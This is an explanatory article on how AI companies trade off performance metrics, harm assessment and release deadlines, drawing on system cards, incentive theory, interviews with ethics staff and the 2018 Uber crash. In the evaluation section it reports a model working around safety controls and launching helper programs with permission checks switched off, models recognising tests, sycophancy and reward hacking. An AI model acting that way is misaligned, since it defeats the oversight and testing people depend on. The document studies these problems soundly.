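# Conflicts between performance metrics, harm assessment and release deadlines in AI product teams

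## What each group measures before an AI product ships

Companies that build AI products, such as chatbots and recommendation systems, have to decide whether and when to release each new version. Some of the staff who inform that decision try to raise a performance metric, a number the company uses to judge a product or a team, such as accuracy on a test, user ratings or daily users. Others do harm assessment, which means trying to find out, before and after release, who the product could hurt, how badly and how often. A product manager or an executive has usually promised someone a release date.

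Improving performance metrics, preventing harm and meeting release deadlines are often compatible aims. People stop using products that hurt them, and a safe product has to ship before it can help anyone. Conflicts start when the aims require the same engineers, the same few weeks and approval from the same person. Many companies also rank one performance metric, the North Star metric, above all the others, so a team with several duties has one number that everyone in the company can see.

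### One update, from training to rollout

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a good deal about how they test new models, but much less about how they pay the people who run the tests. Outsiders have to infer that from the targets that usually come with each job and from interviews with staff.

To update a model that has already learned from a very large body of text, engineers first train it further on examples of good answers. Then they have it write its own answers, score them, and adjust the model towards the answers that score well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the scores come from several sources, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their welfare.) Researchers decide how much each source counts, so the trade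 between performance and harm begins before any reviewer has seen the model. These researchers are responsible for improving the model, and they can check their progress on a snapshot of it at any time.

The next step is offline evaluation, which tests the model on prepared questions or tasks, without real users. The developer's own engineers do most of it. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's testing and known risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, covers more than thirty capability tests in fields from software to organic chemistry. Each test gives a score that an engineer can compare with the previous version's, and the engineer's team has the job of raising that score.

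Safety staff run offline tests too. They send the model requests for help with fraud or violence and count the unsafe answers. A model that refused everything would pass such a test, so they also count needless refusals. OpenAI reported improvements on both measures for its September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, using requests from real traffic and from human testers. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) discusses two known weaknesses of prepared questions. Good results may not carry over to real use, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Not every bad result stops a release. Staff call a test or concern launch-blocking if it can stop one, and in early 2025 OpenAI reserved that status mostly for tests of what a malicious user could do.

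In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully. Developers use in-house specialists, outside experts and paid crowd workers for this. The results are mostly transcripts of failures, which show that a failure can happen but not how often it will. An outside tester earns a fee or recognition for finding a serious fault. A salaried tester who finds the same fault a week before launch creates work for colleagues, and once the engineers fix it, no dashboard records the harm they prevented.

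Employees then often use the model for their own work while the company watches its behaviour closely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) places this stage between research and public release. Next, product managers and data scientists run an A/B test, in which some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the company compares their behaviour. The test produces thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, preferences between paired answers, and usage patterns. Within days, the product manager has a number very close to the one the company uses to judge product managers.

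A review gate is a point in development that a product may not pass without approval from a named person or board. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, staff write down why the remaining risk is acceptable, drawing on recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group. If the risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. The decision is based on test results and expert opinions, and OpenAI calls it a holistic judgement. Reviewers are responsible for any disasters they let through and for compliance, since OpenAI also uses the framework to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

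The last step is gradual rollout. A few users get the product first, then more, while operations and support staff watch for faults and complaints. These staff are responsible for keeping the service running and fixing problems quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's plan to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers before anyone else. Outsiders sometimes seek control over rollout too. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government asked the company to release an earlier model, GPT-5.6, with approval for each customer. Rollout is the first step that produces much evidence about actual harm to people. Advocates of early release therefore have a serious argument, because some faults only show up in use, and a company that can withdraw an update quickly may learn about them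 while keeping the harm tolerable. The argument is weaker where the harm is irreversible or falls on people who never chose to use the product.

### Why performance numbers arrive first

The difference in speed is partly statistical. If half of a chatbot's ratings are thumbs-up, an A/B test needs about 10,000 rated answers for each version to detect a rise to 52 per cent. This assumes the usual conventions of a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real change. Users provide the ratings for free, and a popular chatbot collects that many quickly. If the old version gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000 and the new version in two, the company needs about 235,000 conversations for each version to detect the increase. A person or another model then has to read every conversation to decide which were dangerous.

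During internal use, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, or launched helper programs with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, a service that gives 100 million responses a day would still produce 10,000 such responses daily.

Harm is also slow. A user who comes to depend on a chatbot for company may do so over months, and a two-week trial will record that user as a satisfied one. Often the injured person is not a user at all. Somebody who loses savings to a fraud that a chatbot helped to write has no thumbs-down button to press, and the fraudster's rating may well be good. (Some benefits are just as hard to count, such as what a student still remembers a year later, and they lose out to daily figures in the same way.)

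OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes any foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That threshold is usable for a cyberattack but fits badly with small injuries to very many people over several years. The company calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and expects to deal with much of that risk by monitoring after release, so pre-release review has little basis for judging this kind of harm.

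Experts can also disagree sharply about the same model. When Anthropic asked specialists how far Mythos 5.1 would help someone plan a chemical attack, two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it zero. Anthropic's test of whether the model could run a covert influence campaign was "inconclusive" because the scores had reached the top of the scale and the campaign's targets were simulated. Anthropic also plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade screening by gene-synthesis companies, because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory. Capability benchmarks also become outdated, but when one coding benchmark does, teams still have thirty others and A/B tests.

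A company can narrow this gap by paying for better measurement. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of its coding agent, Codex. That many tasks is enough to detect some fairly rare misbehaviour. Such a test counts what the model does, but the company can still only estimate how many people would get hurt as a result.

### What a fixed date does to the last step

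When a release date is fixed, the last steps in the plan lose time whenever an earlier step runs late. Suppose a plan gives three weeks to training, two to testing and one to review. If training overruns by a week and the date doesn't move, testing and review share two weeks instead of three, even though nobody decided that they matter less.

Harm assessment comes near the end because testers need the version that will ship. Anthropic tests several snapshots during training but bases its final judgement of risk on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Red teaming also has no natural finish. If a red team stops after four days instead of ten, it reports fewer faults, and readers can't tell from the list alone whether the product is safe or the testing was cut short. A skipped benchmark is easier to notice because it leaves a blank in the results table.

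Starting safety assessment earlier helps up to a point. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any large reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model learns from scored answers. A launch date can't cut into the time for a review at that stage in quite the same way, but the model will keep changing after the review.

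Release deadlines are useful because customers plan around them, and without one a cautious team can keep testing indefinitely. Safeguards can also hinder honest users. OpenAI warned that its extra checks on Astra could slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. A deadline is a crude way to make someone weigh these drawbacks, and it does damage when the search for harm is the only work left to cut.

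### When only one of two tasks has a number

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law doesn't specify how strong an incentive a company should use. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked that out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* for an employee with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. Their running example was a teacher who teaches both basic skills and higher-order thinking, when tests can measure only the basic skills. In an AI team, the measurable task might be raising user ratings and the other might be looking for harm.

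The employee chooses an amount of effort for each task and bears a private cost, in fatigue and lost time, that depends on both. The employer gains from both efforts but sees only a noisy measure of the first, and pays a fixed salary plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. A larger bonus draws out more effort on the first task. It also makes the employee's income depend more on luck, and somebody who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. The bonus rate that gives employer and employee the largest joint gain is

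α = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·σ²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

where

- α is the bonus per unit of measured performance;
- B1 and B2 are the employer's gains from one more unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task;
- C11 and C22 are the rates at which an extra unit of effort on each task gets more costly to the employee as effort on that task rises;
- C12 is the amount by which more effort on one task raises the cost of an extra unit on the other, and is positive when the tasks compete for the same time and attention;
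- r is the employee's dislike of risk;
- σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure.

The numerator is the employer's net gain from one more unit of effort on the first task. The second task earns no bonus, so the employee works on it only until a little more effort would be a burden. Each unit of effort added to the first task brings that point nearer, and the employee cuts effort on the second by C12/C22. The employer therefore gains B1 and loses B2 times C12/C22. The denominator accounts for risk and lowers the bonus further when the measure is noisy.

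In this example, B1, B2, C11, C22 and r all equal 1, σ² is 0.25, and effort on each task is counted from the level that staff would supply without a bonus. If the tasks do not compete, C12 is 0 and the best bonus is 1/1.25, or 0.80. If they do compete, with C12 at 0.5, each extra unit of effort on the measured task removes half a unit from the other, and the best bonus falls to 0.5/1.1875, or about 0.42. The table also includes an employer who overlooks the competition between tasks and leaves the bonus at 0.80. Joint gain is the value of the effort to the employer, less its cost to the employee and the cost of risk, compared with paying no bonus.

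| Case | Bonus rate | Change in measured effort | Change in unmeasured effort | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks do not compete | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Tasks compete, best bonus | 0.42 | +0.56 | −0.28 | 0.14 |
| Tasks compete, bonus left at 0.80 | 0.80 | +1.07 | −0.53 | 0.03 |

If the bonus is left too high, almost all of the joint gain is lost. Measured effort is nearly double what it is under the best bonus, so a manager who looked only at that metric would call the scheme a success.

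In the same article, Holmstrom and Milgrom observed that contracts for remodelling a home seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. They attributed the difference to commercial buyers being able to specify and check quality, which homeowners mostly cannot do. If the contractor can shift attention freely between speed and care, and a job done with no care is worthless, the homeowner's best contract has no bonus for speed, even if the contractor does not mind risk. Applied to software, this reasoning implies that a reward for shipping on time is safer the better the company can check everything else about the product.

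The article's second remedy is to split the jobs. An employer does best to give easily measured tasks to one worker, with a strong incentive, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with a weak one. Many AI companies do something similar, with growth targets for product teams and separate safety teams. The split protects the time safety staff spend looking for harm. It does less to relieve deadline pressure, because both teams still need the same release candidate before the same date. The article's model also doesn't include a launch decision over which the teams could disagree.

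The reasoning applies to the AI system as well as to the staff. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives the example of a system told to get coffee, which must also avoid harming the people in the break room. Training that rewards only the measurable task may make the system worse at the other. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) extends the 1991 result to systems that raise their scores without doing what their designers wanted. If a team earns its bonus on user ratings and also trains its model on them, neither the bonus nor the training accounts for harms that the ratings miss.

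### What the model leaves out

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model includes professional conscience only as a constant. They assume that people do some unmeasured work without a bonus because they don't mind it or even like it. The example needs that assumption because workers can withdraw 0.28 units of care only if they were already giving at least that much. But conscience changes with events. An engineer who finds something frightening may work on it all weekend without extra pay, and one who has seen three warnings go unanswered may stop looking for problems.

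Reputation can replace the bonus as an incentive. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) builds on a version of the two-task problem in which an employee's pay depends on what the market expects of them. This could push an AI researcher toward either performance or preventing harm, since future employers notice a record-breaking model more easily than a disaster that never happened, but they also notice a public disaster.

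The employer in the model receives the whole benefit of both tasks, but a real company that harms outsiders may pay for only part of the damage. If it pays for half, B2 falls from 1 to 0.5 and its best bonus on the measured task rises from 0.42 to 0.63. Courts and regulators can lower that bonus again by increasing the company's liability. The model also treats the set of tasks the employer can measure as fixed, though companies have some choice about that. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018) treats measurement as a limited budget, which the employer should divide among tasks according to how strongly staff are inclined to neglect each one. On that view, a company with thirty capability tests and one shaky test for manipulation has that mix partly because of how it chose to spend its measurement budget.

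Disagreement about what counts as harm is the hardest of these to add, because the formula assumes that the employer knows the value of B2. If one sincere colleague puts B2 at 0.5 and another puts it at 2, the first would choose a bonus of 0.63 and the second would choose zero. A nurse who needs to know a drug dose may see a refusal as a needless harm while a colleague who worries about poisoners sees it as a precaution, and no pay scheme can settle which of them is right.

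## What product managers and ethics staff report about their incentives

The two-task model predicts that staff will neglect work that earns them nothing. Researchers mostly have to ask staff whether this happens in AI companies, because the companies seldom publish their bonus rules or let outsiders attend launch meetings. Until recently, most of the people they asked worked on harm assessment, which goes under names such as responsible AI, AI ethics, and trust and safety. Here, "ethics staff" means everyone who does this work.

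### Who answered

The earlier evidence comes mainly from 77 interviews in three studies. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. They recorded only 11 of the interviews and relied on notes for the rest. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, of whom 21 had worked on AI ethics. Many of the others refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer held interviews between February and July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies.

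All three research teams found people partly through referrals from earlier interviewees, so nobody can tell from these interviews how common a problem is. The interviews could overstate or understate it, since people with a grievance may be keener to talk and people with the most to lose may stay silent. The researchers also had no launch records to check the stories against, and when an ethics worker said a product team had ignored a warning, that team wasn't there to reply.

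*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 25 product managers in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and a survey of 303 people in product jobs in several countries. The final version appeared in June 2026 at FAccT, a computing conference. The project received funding from Google, and a large Californian technology company forwarded the interview invitation on the understanding that it would not see the data.

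The survey sample is much broader than the interview sample. Respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and earned $4 each. About half were product managers and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. Only 19.8 per cent worked in information technology, and the questions were about using generative AI tools, which can include tasks such as writing advertising copy with a chatbot. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the few hundred people who decide when a leading developer releases a model.

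### Launches come first and reviewers come late

Ali and colleagues found three barriers to ethics work: launches take priority, ethics is hard to put into numbers, and frequent reorganisations break up working relationships.

Interviewees told Ali and colleagues that engineers and product managers were mostly friendly and often keen to help, until a recommendation threatened the launch date. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company (all interviewees' names are pseudonyms), recalled that teams weren't antagonistic but said they had no time. Company leaders set the dates, partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers decided how to use the weeks available. An ethics worker who wanted a new dataset, or people to run a fairness evaluation, sometimes had to ask the product team to fund it from the project's budget.

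Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after they had trained the model, when few easy fixes were left. A team can still filter a finished model's answers, but collecting different training data would mean going back several months. One engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues that, because product teams nearly always thought about ethics last, it made sense to recommend only fixes that would still work at that stage. Some of these were crude, such as a list of blocked terms that one company applied to all its systems before public demonstrations of its main new products. The list broke some of those systems.

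An applied scientist in the same interviews joined a high-priority launch three months before release and was told to do their best and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had written ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure. A product manager who tried to track upcoming launches to plan their ethics work said that teams sometimes kept their release dates secret.

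Varanasi and Goyal interviewed 23 practitioners at ten organisations for *It is currently hodgepodge* (2023). One of them, a content designer at a health technology company, described late consultation from the perspective of the person seeking advice. About a month before publication, the designer would ask a knowledgeable colleague for the "bare minimum" that the company's principles required. Sometimes the colleague had never considered the question and thought it would take a month or much longer to answer, so the designer could not follow the principles on time despite trying to.

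Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought product teams had reason to be annoyed when major suggestions arrived near the end, and that contacting ethics staff early would prevent most of the anger. He wondered why teams came so late. One likely reason is that product teams plan in periods of two weeks to three months, as Ahlawat and colleagues heard, and an early review takes time from the current period to prevent trouble in a later one. Another likely reason is that ethics teams can be hard to find. A manager of one advisory programme told Varanasi and Goyal that its internal web pages sent people to many different places. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only six replied, a very small sample, and one of the six had heard of an ethics team at their company.

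### Proof of loss and the missing pass mark

Dave, who worked in trust and safety, told Ali and colleagues that quarterly goals get in the way of doing a good job, however much people want to. Early in his career, someone told him that everything would change if he could get the chief executive to make one of the company's North Star metrics about ethics or fairness.

Without such a metric, ethics staff had to argue in terms of the existing ones. James, a doctoral student, interned for three months at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team studied whether to make the company's AI products more responsible by adding friction, small obstacles that slow users down. To win the argument, the team had to show that the company would lose more money without the friction than with it, and James never saw anyone manage this during his internship.

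The evidence would have been very hard to get. The team would have had to link something on the platform to an injury in the outside world, estimate how often that happened, and predict what the company would lose in users, fines or advertising. The company's data systems were of little use for this, but any loss of engagement from adding friction would show up directly in its figures. If the team could not prove its case, the company went on building features that raised engagement. This is one intern's account of one company, but under the rule it describes, a harm that fell entirely on outsiders would not be considered.

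Another participant recommended fairness toolkits, programs that compare how well a model works for different groups of people. Engineers asked him what score they had to reach, 80 per cent or 85. He often had no clear answer, and there was none in the law either.

The engineers were asking a sensible question. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 95 per cent of words right for one accent and 88 per cent for another. That gap may be a nuisance to fix later if the product takes shopping lists, but a reason not to launch if it handles emergency calls. The toolkit calculates the gap, but someone has to judge whether it is acceptable. If the ethics worker won't set a threshold, the engineer has an open-ended task and a fixed deadline, and will probably work on tasks that can be finished instead. But once there is a threshold, teams may aim just above it and stop thinking about the people whose speech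 is recognised less accurately.

Ethics staff also tried to describe their work in terms of metrics that product teams already used. Practitioners interviewed by Rakova and colleagues translated it into clicks, new users and the rate at which customers leave, though some considered misleading metrics a greater threat than having none. Others argued that fixing a problem before launch was much cheaper than fixing it afterwards. Kate, one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead told them she was there to help make a better product.

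By 2023 some companies had put fairness metrics into the software that runs their A/B tests, so that engineers saw them beside the business results. One participant told Ahlawat and colleagues that getting people to act on the metrics was a separate problem. Ethics staff generally had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, because fixing a problem, unlike measuring it, may require the product team to give up a feature or a month of work.

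The most effective argument for ethics work was that the law required it. According to one participant, a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could overrule any number of unhappy executives. Appeals to product quality also worked, and so did a public scandal while it lasted. If a fairness problem posed no near-term legal risk and fixing it would seriously harm the product, a product manager on an ethics team saw "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". In response, some teams moved from explaining how models reach their decisions to legal compliance work. Projects for small groups of users were hard to justify. The title *Minimum Viable Ethics* refers to the "minimum viable product", the simplest version that a team can usefully release.

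### Reorganisations and lost colleagues

Many software companies use Agile management, in which teams break projects into small tasks, release often and change direction readily. Some companies reorganise their staff just as readily. James, an intern, had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects earlier colleagues had already tried.

Reorganisations disrupt product teams too, but a product manager keeps formal authority over the product when colleagues change. Ethics staff mostly relied on personal influence. Dave used to find out who on a product team the others listened to and make sure that person attended when he presented results. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, described having to contact engineers often enough to get answers but not so often that they lost patience. A reorganisation can suddenly end this kind of understanding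 with a team, which can take months to build.

Departures have a similar effect. Several participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study were laid off before or after their interviews. On the product side, the developers of some models had left the company, and nobody who remained understood those models from end to end. Ethics workers had to piece together what such a model did and which other systems used its output.

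### How a policy comes apart from a launch

Sociologists use the word "decoupling" for a lasting gap between an organisation's stated policy and its daily practice or results. Ali and colleagues distinguish cases where people don't follow the policy from cases where they follow it but it doesn't produce the intended outcome.

When Smith and colleagues asked a product manager, Danny, about his employer's principles for responsible AI, he looked them up on Google during the call. This suggests that the principles had little effect on his decisions at the time.

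The case of the scientist with three months before launch is closer to the other form. The company had guidelines and a release procedure, and it called in a specialist who did an assessment, all of which would look good in an annual report. But the colleagues who called in the specialist had already made clear that the findings would not matter. A fairness metric has the same defect when engineers see it and do not act on it.

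These conflicts can arise even when everyone is sincere. An executive may approve a set of principles and a manager may defend a launch date, each assuming that somebody else has reconciled the two. Ali and colleagues reject the simple charge of "ethics washing", or pretending to care about ethics for the sake of reputation, because ethics staff did get some products changed. Their success depended heavily on who was on the product team and how well they got on with its members.

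Siva, a director at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team. He said a small team couldn't audit every product, and each product team had its own standards, launch reviews and launch metrics. He had never noticed an ethical problem shortly before or after a launch, and thought such problems rarely arose in a well-managed company. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva was right that a small team can't audit every product, and product teams' own reviews may catch many problems. But reviewers who don't check for racial bias won't find it, and a director who relies on their reviews will sincerely report that there was none.

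A company could measure its own decoupling fairly easily. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a change pushes a bias metric past its limit and is still approved. Some of Ali and colleagues' participants said their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development, which sent sensitive products to a committee for approval. Only a small minority worked under such a system, but they mostly liked it.

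### What it costs to object

Eleven of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed were doing responsible-AI work as volunteers in late 2019, on top of their official jobs. Fourteen of the 26 did the work alone. Volunteers struggled to present it in their performance reviews, which had no place for it, and some risked their own promotion to investigate possible bias in models about to go into use. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had found something.

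Paid ethics staff faced a different risk. Sam told Ali and colleagues that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky, because the normal process had no step for this and objectors had to appeal to senior leaders. Dave had started the ethics programme at a previous employer and later resigned. He expected that if a problem emerged near a launch, he would be the one to see it and would in effect have to become an unprotected whistleblower. He also thought the people companies left to deliver such news were too junior to make the decision.

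Participants from minority backgrounds described heavier pressure. Ayesha, a Black woman, said that people who had experienced discrimination often cared most about the work and felt they had to speak up. When colleagues responded with contempt, she felt she had to stay diplomatic. Many participants mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose 2020 departure from Google was widely reported, as an example of what could happen.

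These accounts mainly describe fear and strain, and the researchers could not compare the careers of people who objected with those of people who kept quiet. But fear can still change what people report. Several people were nervous about letting Ali and colleagues record or quote them, even under a false name.

Respondents to Smith and colleagues' survey reported milder problems than the ethics staff did. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, they rated business pressure, such as speed to market, 3.65 on average as an obstacle to responsible use. Discomfort about raising issues averaged 2.92, and worry about being seen as a troublemaker averaged 2.59. Most of these respondents were not employed to raise objections, which may explain much of the difference. Respondents who complained of a lack of incentives reported more business pressure than the others (4.03 against 3.43) and somewhat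 more discomfort about raising issues (3.13 against 2.79).

At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine learning conference, several groups proposed giving employees, internal committees, investors and board members a veto over AI systems that nobody could overrule. This would answer the complaint that ethics staff have no authority. It would not help someone in Dave's position much unless the company also protected the person who used the veto, since a junior employee who cancels a launch will be less popular than one who only advised against it. A veto that nobody can overrule would also make reviewers' mistakes permanent.

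### The product team's case

Product teams told ethics staff that they knew their own systems best, and often they did. One team resented being told "what's right on our platform", as a participant in Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews put it. Product teams were partly responsible for what ethics staff didn't know. One ethics team could not access a test version that matched the real product, so it had to write programs to copy data from the real one. When product teams designed fixes without consulting anyone, ethics staff sometimes had to repair or rebuild them.

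A reviewer who applies a general rule to an unfamiliar product can do harm. A participant who oversaw a model for health recommendations gave Varanasi and Goyal an example. Some ethnic groups have a higher risk of certain diseases, so an accurate model will predict those diseases more often for them. A reviewer who checks only whether the predictions are equal across groups will call the model biased, and "correcting" it could cause patients to miss a useful warning. Reviewers also need to know about the disease to tell a real difference in risk from a bias in the data.

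Vague requests also cause problems. Jae, a product manager interviewed by Smith and colleagues, said that many people didn't know what to test, why they had to test it or how to think about risk. Jae also said that promotion depended heavily on shipping, so a company that stops people from shipping without telling them how to proceed holds back their careers as well as their product. Jae thought this would be a disaster for the company.

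Some ethics staff agreed that the decision belonged to the product side. The applied scientist with three months before launch was frustrated when teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful to people and affordable to run. Others defended early release because some faults only show up in use, and one supported marketing a product as very experimental so that users would expect mistakes. The argument for early release is stronger for unknown faults than for known ones. Participants at different companies said that people inside the company already knew about some of the generative AI problems that dominated the news after a launch, but the company had not made fixing them a priority.

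### Gatekeepers or guardrails

Ethics staff and engineers in earlier research saw product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a product ships and whether there is time to look for harm first. Product managers described themselves more modestly to Smith and colleagues, as people who uphold the standards that senior leaders set, without claiming independent authority over ethical questions. Smith and colleagues call this self-image a "guardrail". The product managers often relied on other teams to tell them about a problem.

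Both descriptions can be accurate. A product manager may have enough power to refuse an ethics worker two weeks of engineering time but too little to move a date the chief executive has announced. An ethics worker whose advice failed also has some reason to exaggerate the product manager's power, while a product manager who shipped something harmful has some reason to play it down. Meanwhile, product managers assumed that an ethics or compliance team was dealing with a risk, when that team was waiting for a product manager to make time for it.

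Smith and colleagues asked every interviewee for specific things that they or their team had done to use generative AI responsibly. Almost all the actions they described were small, such as checking whether a web address in a chatbot's answer existed or keeping private data out of an outside company's model. Almost none were larger steps, such as delaying a product. Perhaps such steps were seldom needed, or perhaps product managers did not feel able to take them, but the interviews can't show which.

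In the survey, 76.6 per cent of respondents cited a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like. Only 17.2 per cent ticked unclear expectations or relevance to their own role, so the complaint is more about what the word means than about who should do the work. A lack of resources or tools was cited by 46.2 per cent, and a lack of incentives by 37.0 per cent. Only 19 per cent said their organisation had clear incentives for responsible use, and 14.2 per cent did adversarial testing, which includes red teaming. These percentages need some caution because the published table also shows that 27.4 per cent ticked "None" when asked about challenges. At least 4 per cent must therefore have ticked both "None" and the lack of clarity, unless the table contains an error.

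### What "fourteen times more likely" means

Smith and colleagues write in their summary that leadership commitment and organisational principles make some responsible practices up to fourteen times more likely. This claim is based on an odds ratio of 14.44 between having a policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing. An odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, so the figure doesn't mean that people with a policy are fourteen times as likely to test. It also doesn't measure the effect of incentives.

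Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. If 10 people in 100 do adversarial testing, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying these odds by 14.44 gives 1.60, or 160 people who test for every 100 who don't. That means about 62 per cent of people test, roughly six times the original 10 per cent. The table repeats this calculation for other survey results, always assuming that 10 per cent of people take the action when their organisation lacks the policy or principles.

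| What the organisation has | What the respondent does | Odds ratio | Share who would do it, from a 10% base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on generative AI | Adversarial testing | 14.44 | 62% |
| Responsible-AI principles | Takes ethics training | 7.06 | 44% |
| Policy on generative AI | Audits the tools | 2.20 | 20% |
| Responsible-AI principles | Protects data privacy | 1.83 | 17% |

The 10 per cent is only an example, and the true base rate for adversarial testing may be lower. If half of the 303 respondents had a policy and nothing else differed between the two groups, an overall rate of 14.2 per cent would be consistent with about 2 per cent testing without a policy and 26 per cent with one. Respondents with a policy would then be about eleven times as likely to test, which is closer to the headline figure. But only about four people without a policy would have done any testing, so two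 or three different answers in that group would change the ratio a great deal.

Incentives were most strongly linked to audits and other work that takes money and several people. They were not significantly linked to protecting data privacy or to transparency measures such as documentation, which one person can often manage alone. This is roughly what the two-task model predicts, since people will do some easy good work without incentives but are less likely to organise an expensive audit without them.

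All of this was self-reported at one point in time, so the correlation can't show whether the policy or the testing came first. A company that already employs red teamers is also likely to have lawyers who write policies, so a small firm that copied the policy might see no increase in testing. The same respondent also reported both the policy and the testing, and someone interested in AI risks is more likely both to run tests and to know that the policy exists.

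## Uber's fatal test-car crash in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber, the ride-hailing company, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the car's sensor data, video of the person in the driver's seat, and documents and interviews from Uber. Unlike the researchers who interviewed ethics staff, the NTSB had company records to check people's accounts against.

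Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own sensors and driving software to a Volvo XC90. An operator employed by Uber sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Uber had not yet launched the product, but the decision to test a prototype on public roads resembled a release decision because it exposed strangers to the prototype's faults.

### The last six seconds

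The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 350 feet away. Full braking could have stopped the car in about 2.1 seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software recorded | What the operator was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 45 | An unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
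| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, standing still or moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 | A bicycle, first standing still, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane, with room to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | A bicycle directly in the car's path; an emergency | Looking down, then up about 1 second before impact |
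| 0.2 | 40 | Start of a gentle slowdown, with an audible alert | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 | Software disengaged | Turning the wheel |

The software predicted an object's movement from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever the type changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as if it had just appeared. It then assumed that an object newly classified as a bicycle in a traffic lane was travelling along that lane, and that an unknown object was standing still. The software did this repeatedly as Herzberg crossed the road, although the sensors tracked her the whole way.

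The software also had no category for pedestrians who meant to cross the road outside a crosswalk. Yet another part of the company trained Uber's operators to expect such pedestrians, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way.

Once the software detected an emergency, a rule that Uber called "action suppression" delayed braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The software counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, or a jerk (the rate at which braking changes) above 5 metres per second cubed. The operator could take over during the delay, but no alarm sounded when it began. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision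 after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any delay in the brakes, gives an impact speed of 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 without the one-second wait but with the same limits on braking. With the looser limit on jerk that Uber adopted later, it would have been a little over 20 mph. The software would have had to predict Herzberg's path earlier to avoid the crash.

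The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber both told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its own system active. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy.

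### What journalists reported about pressure

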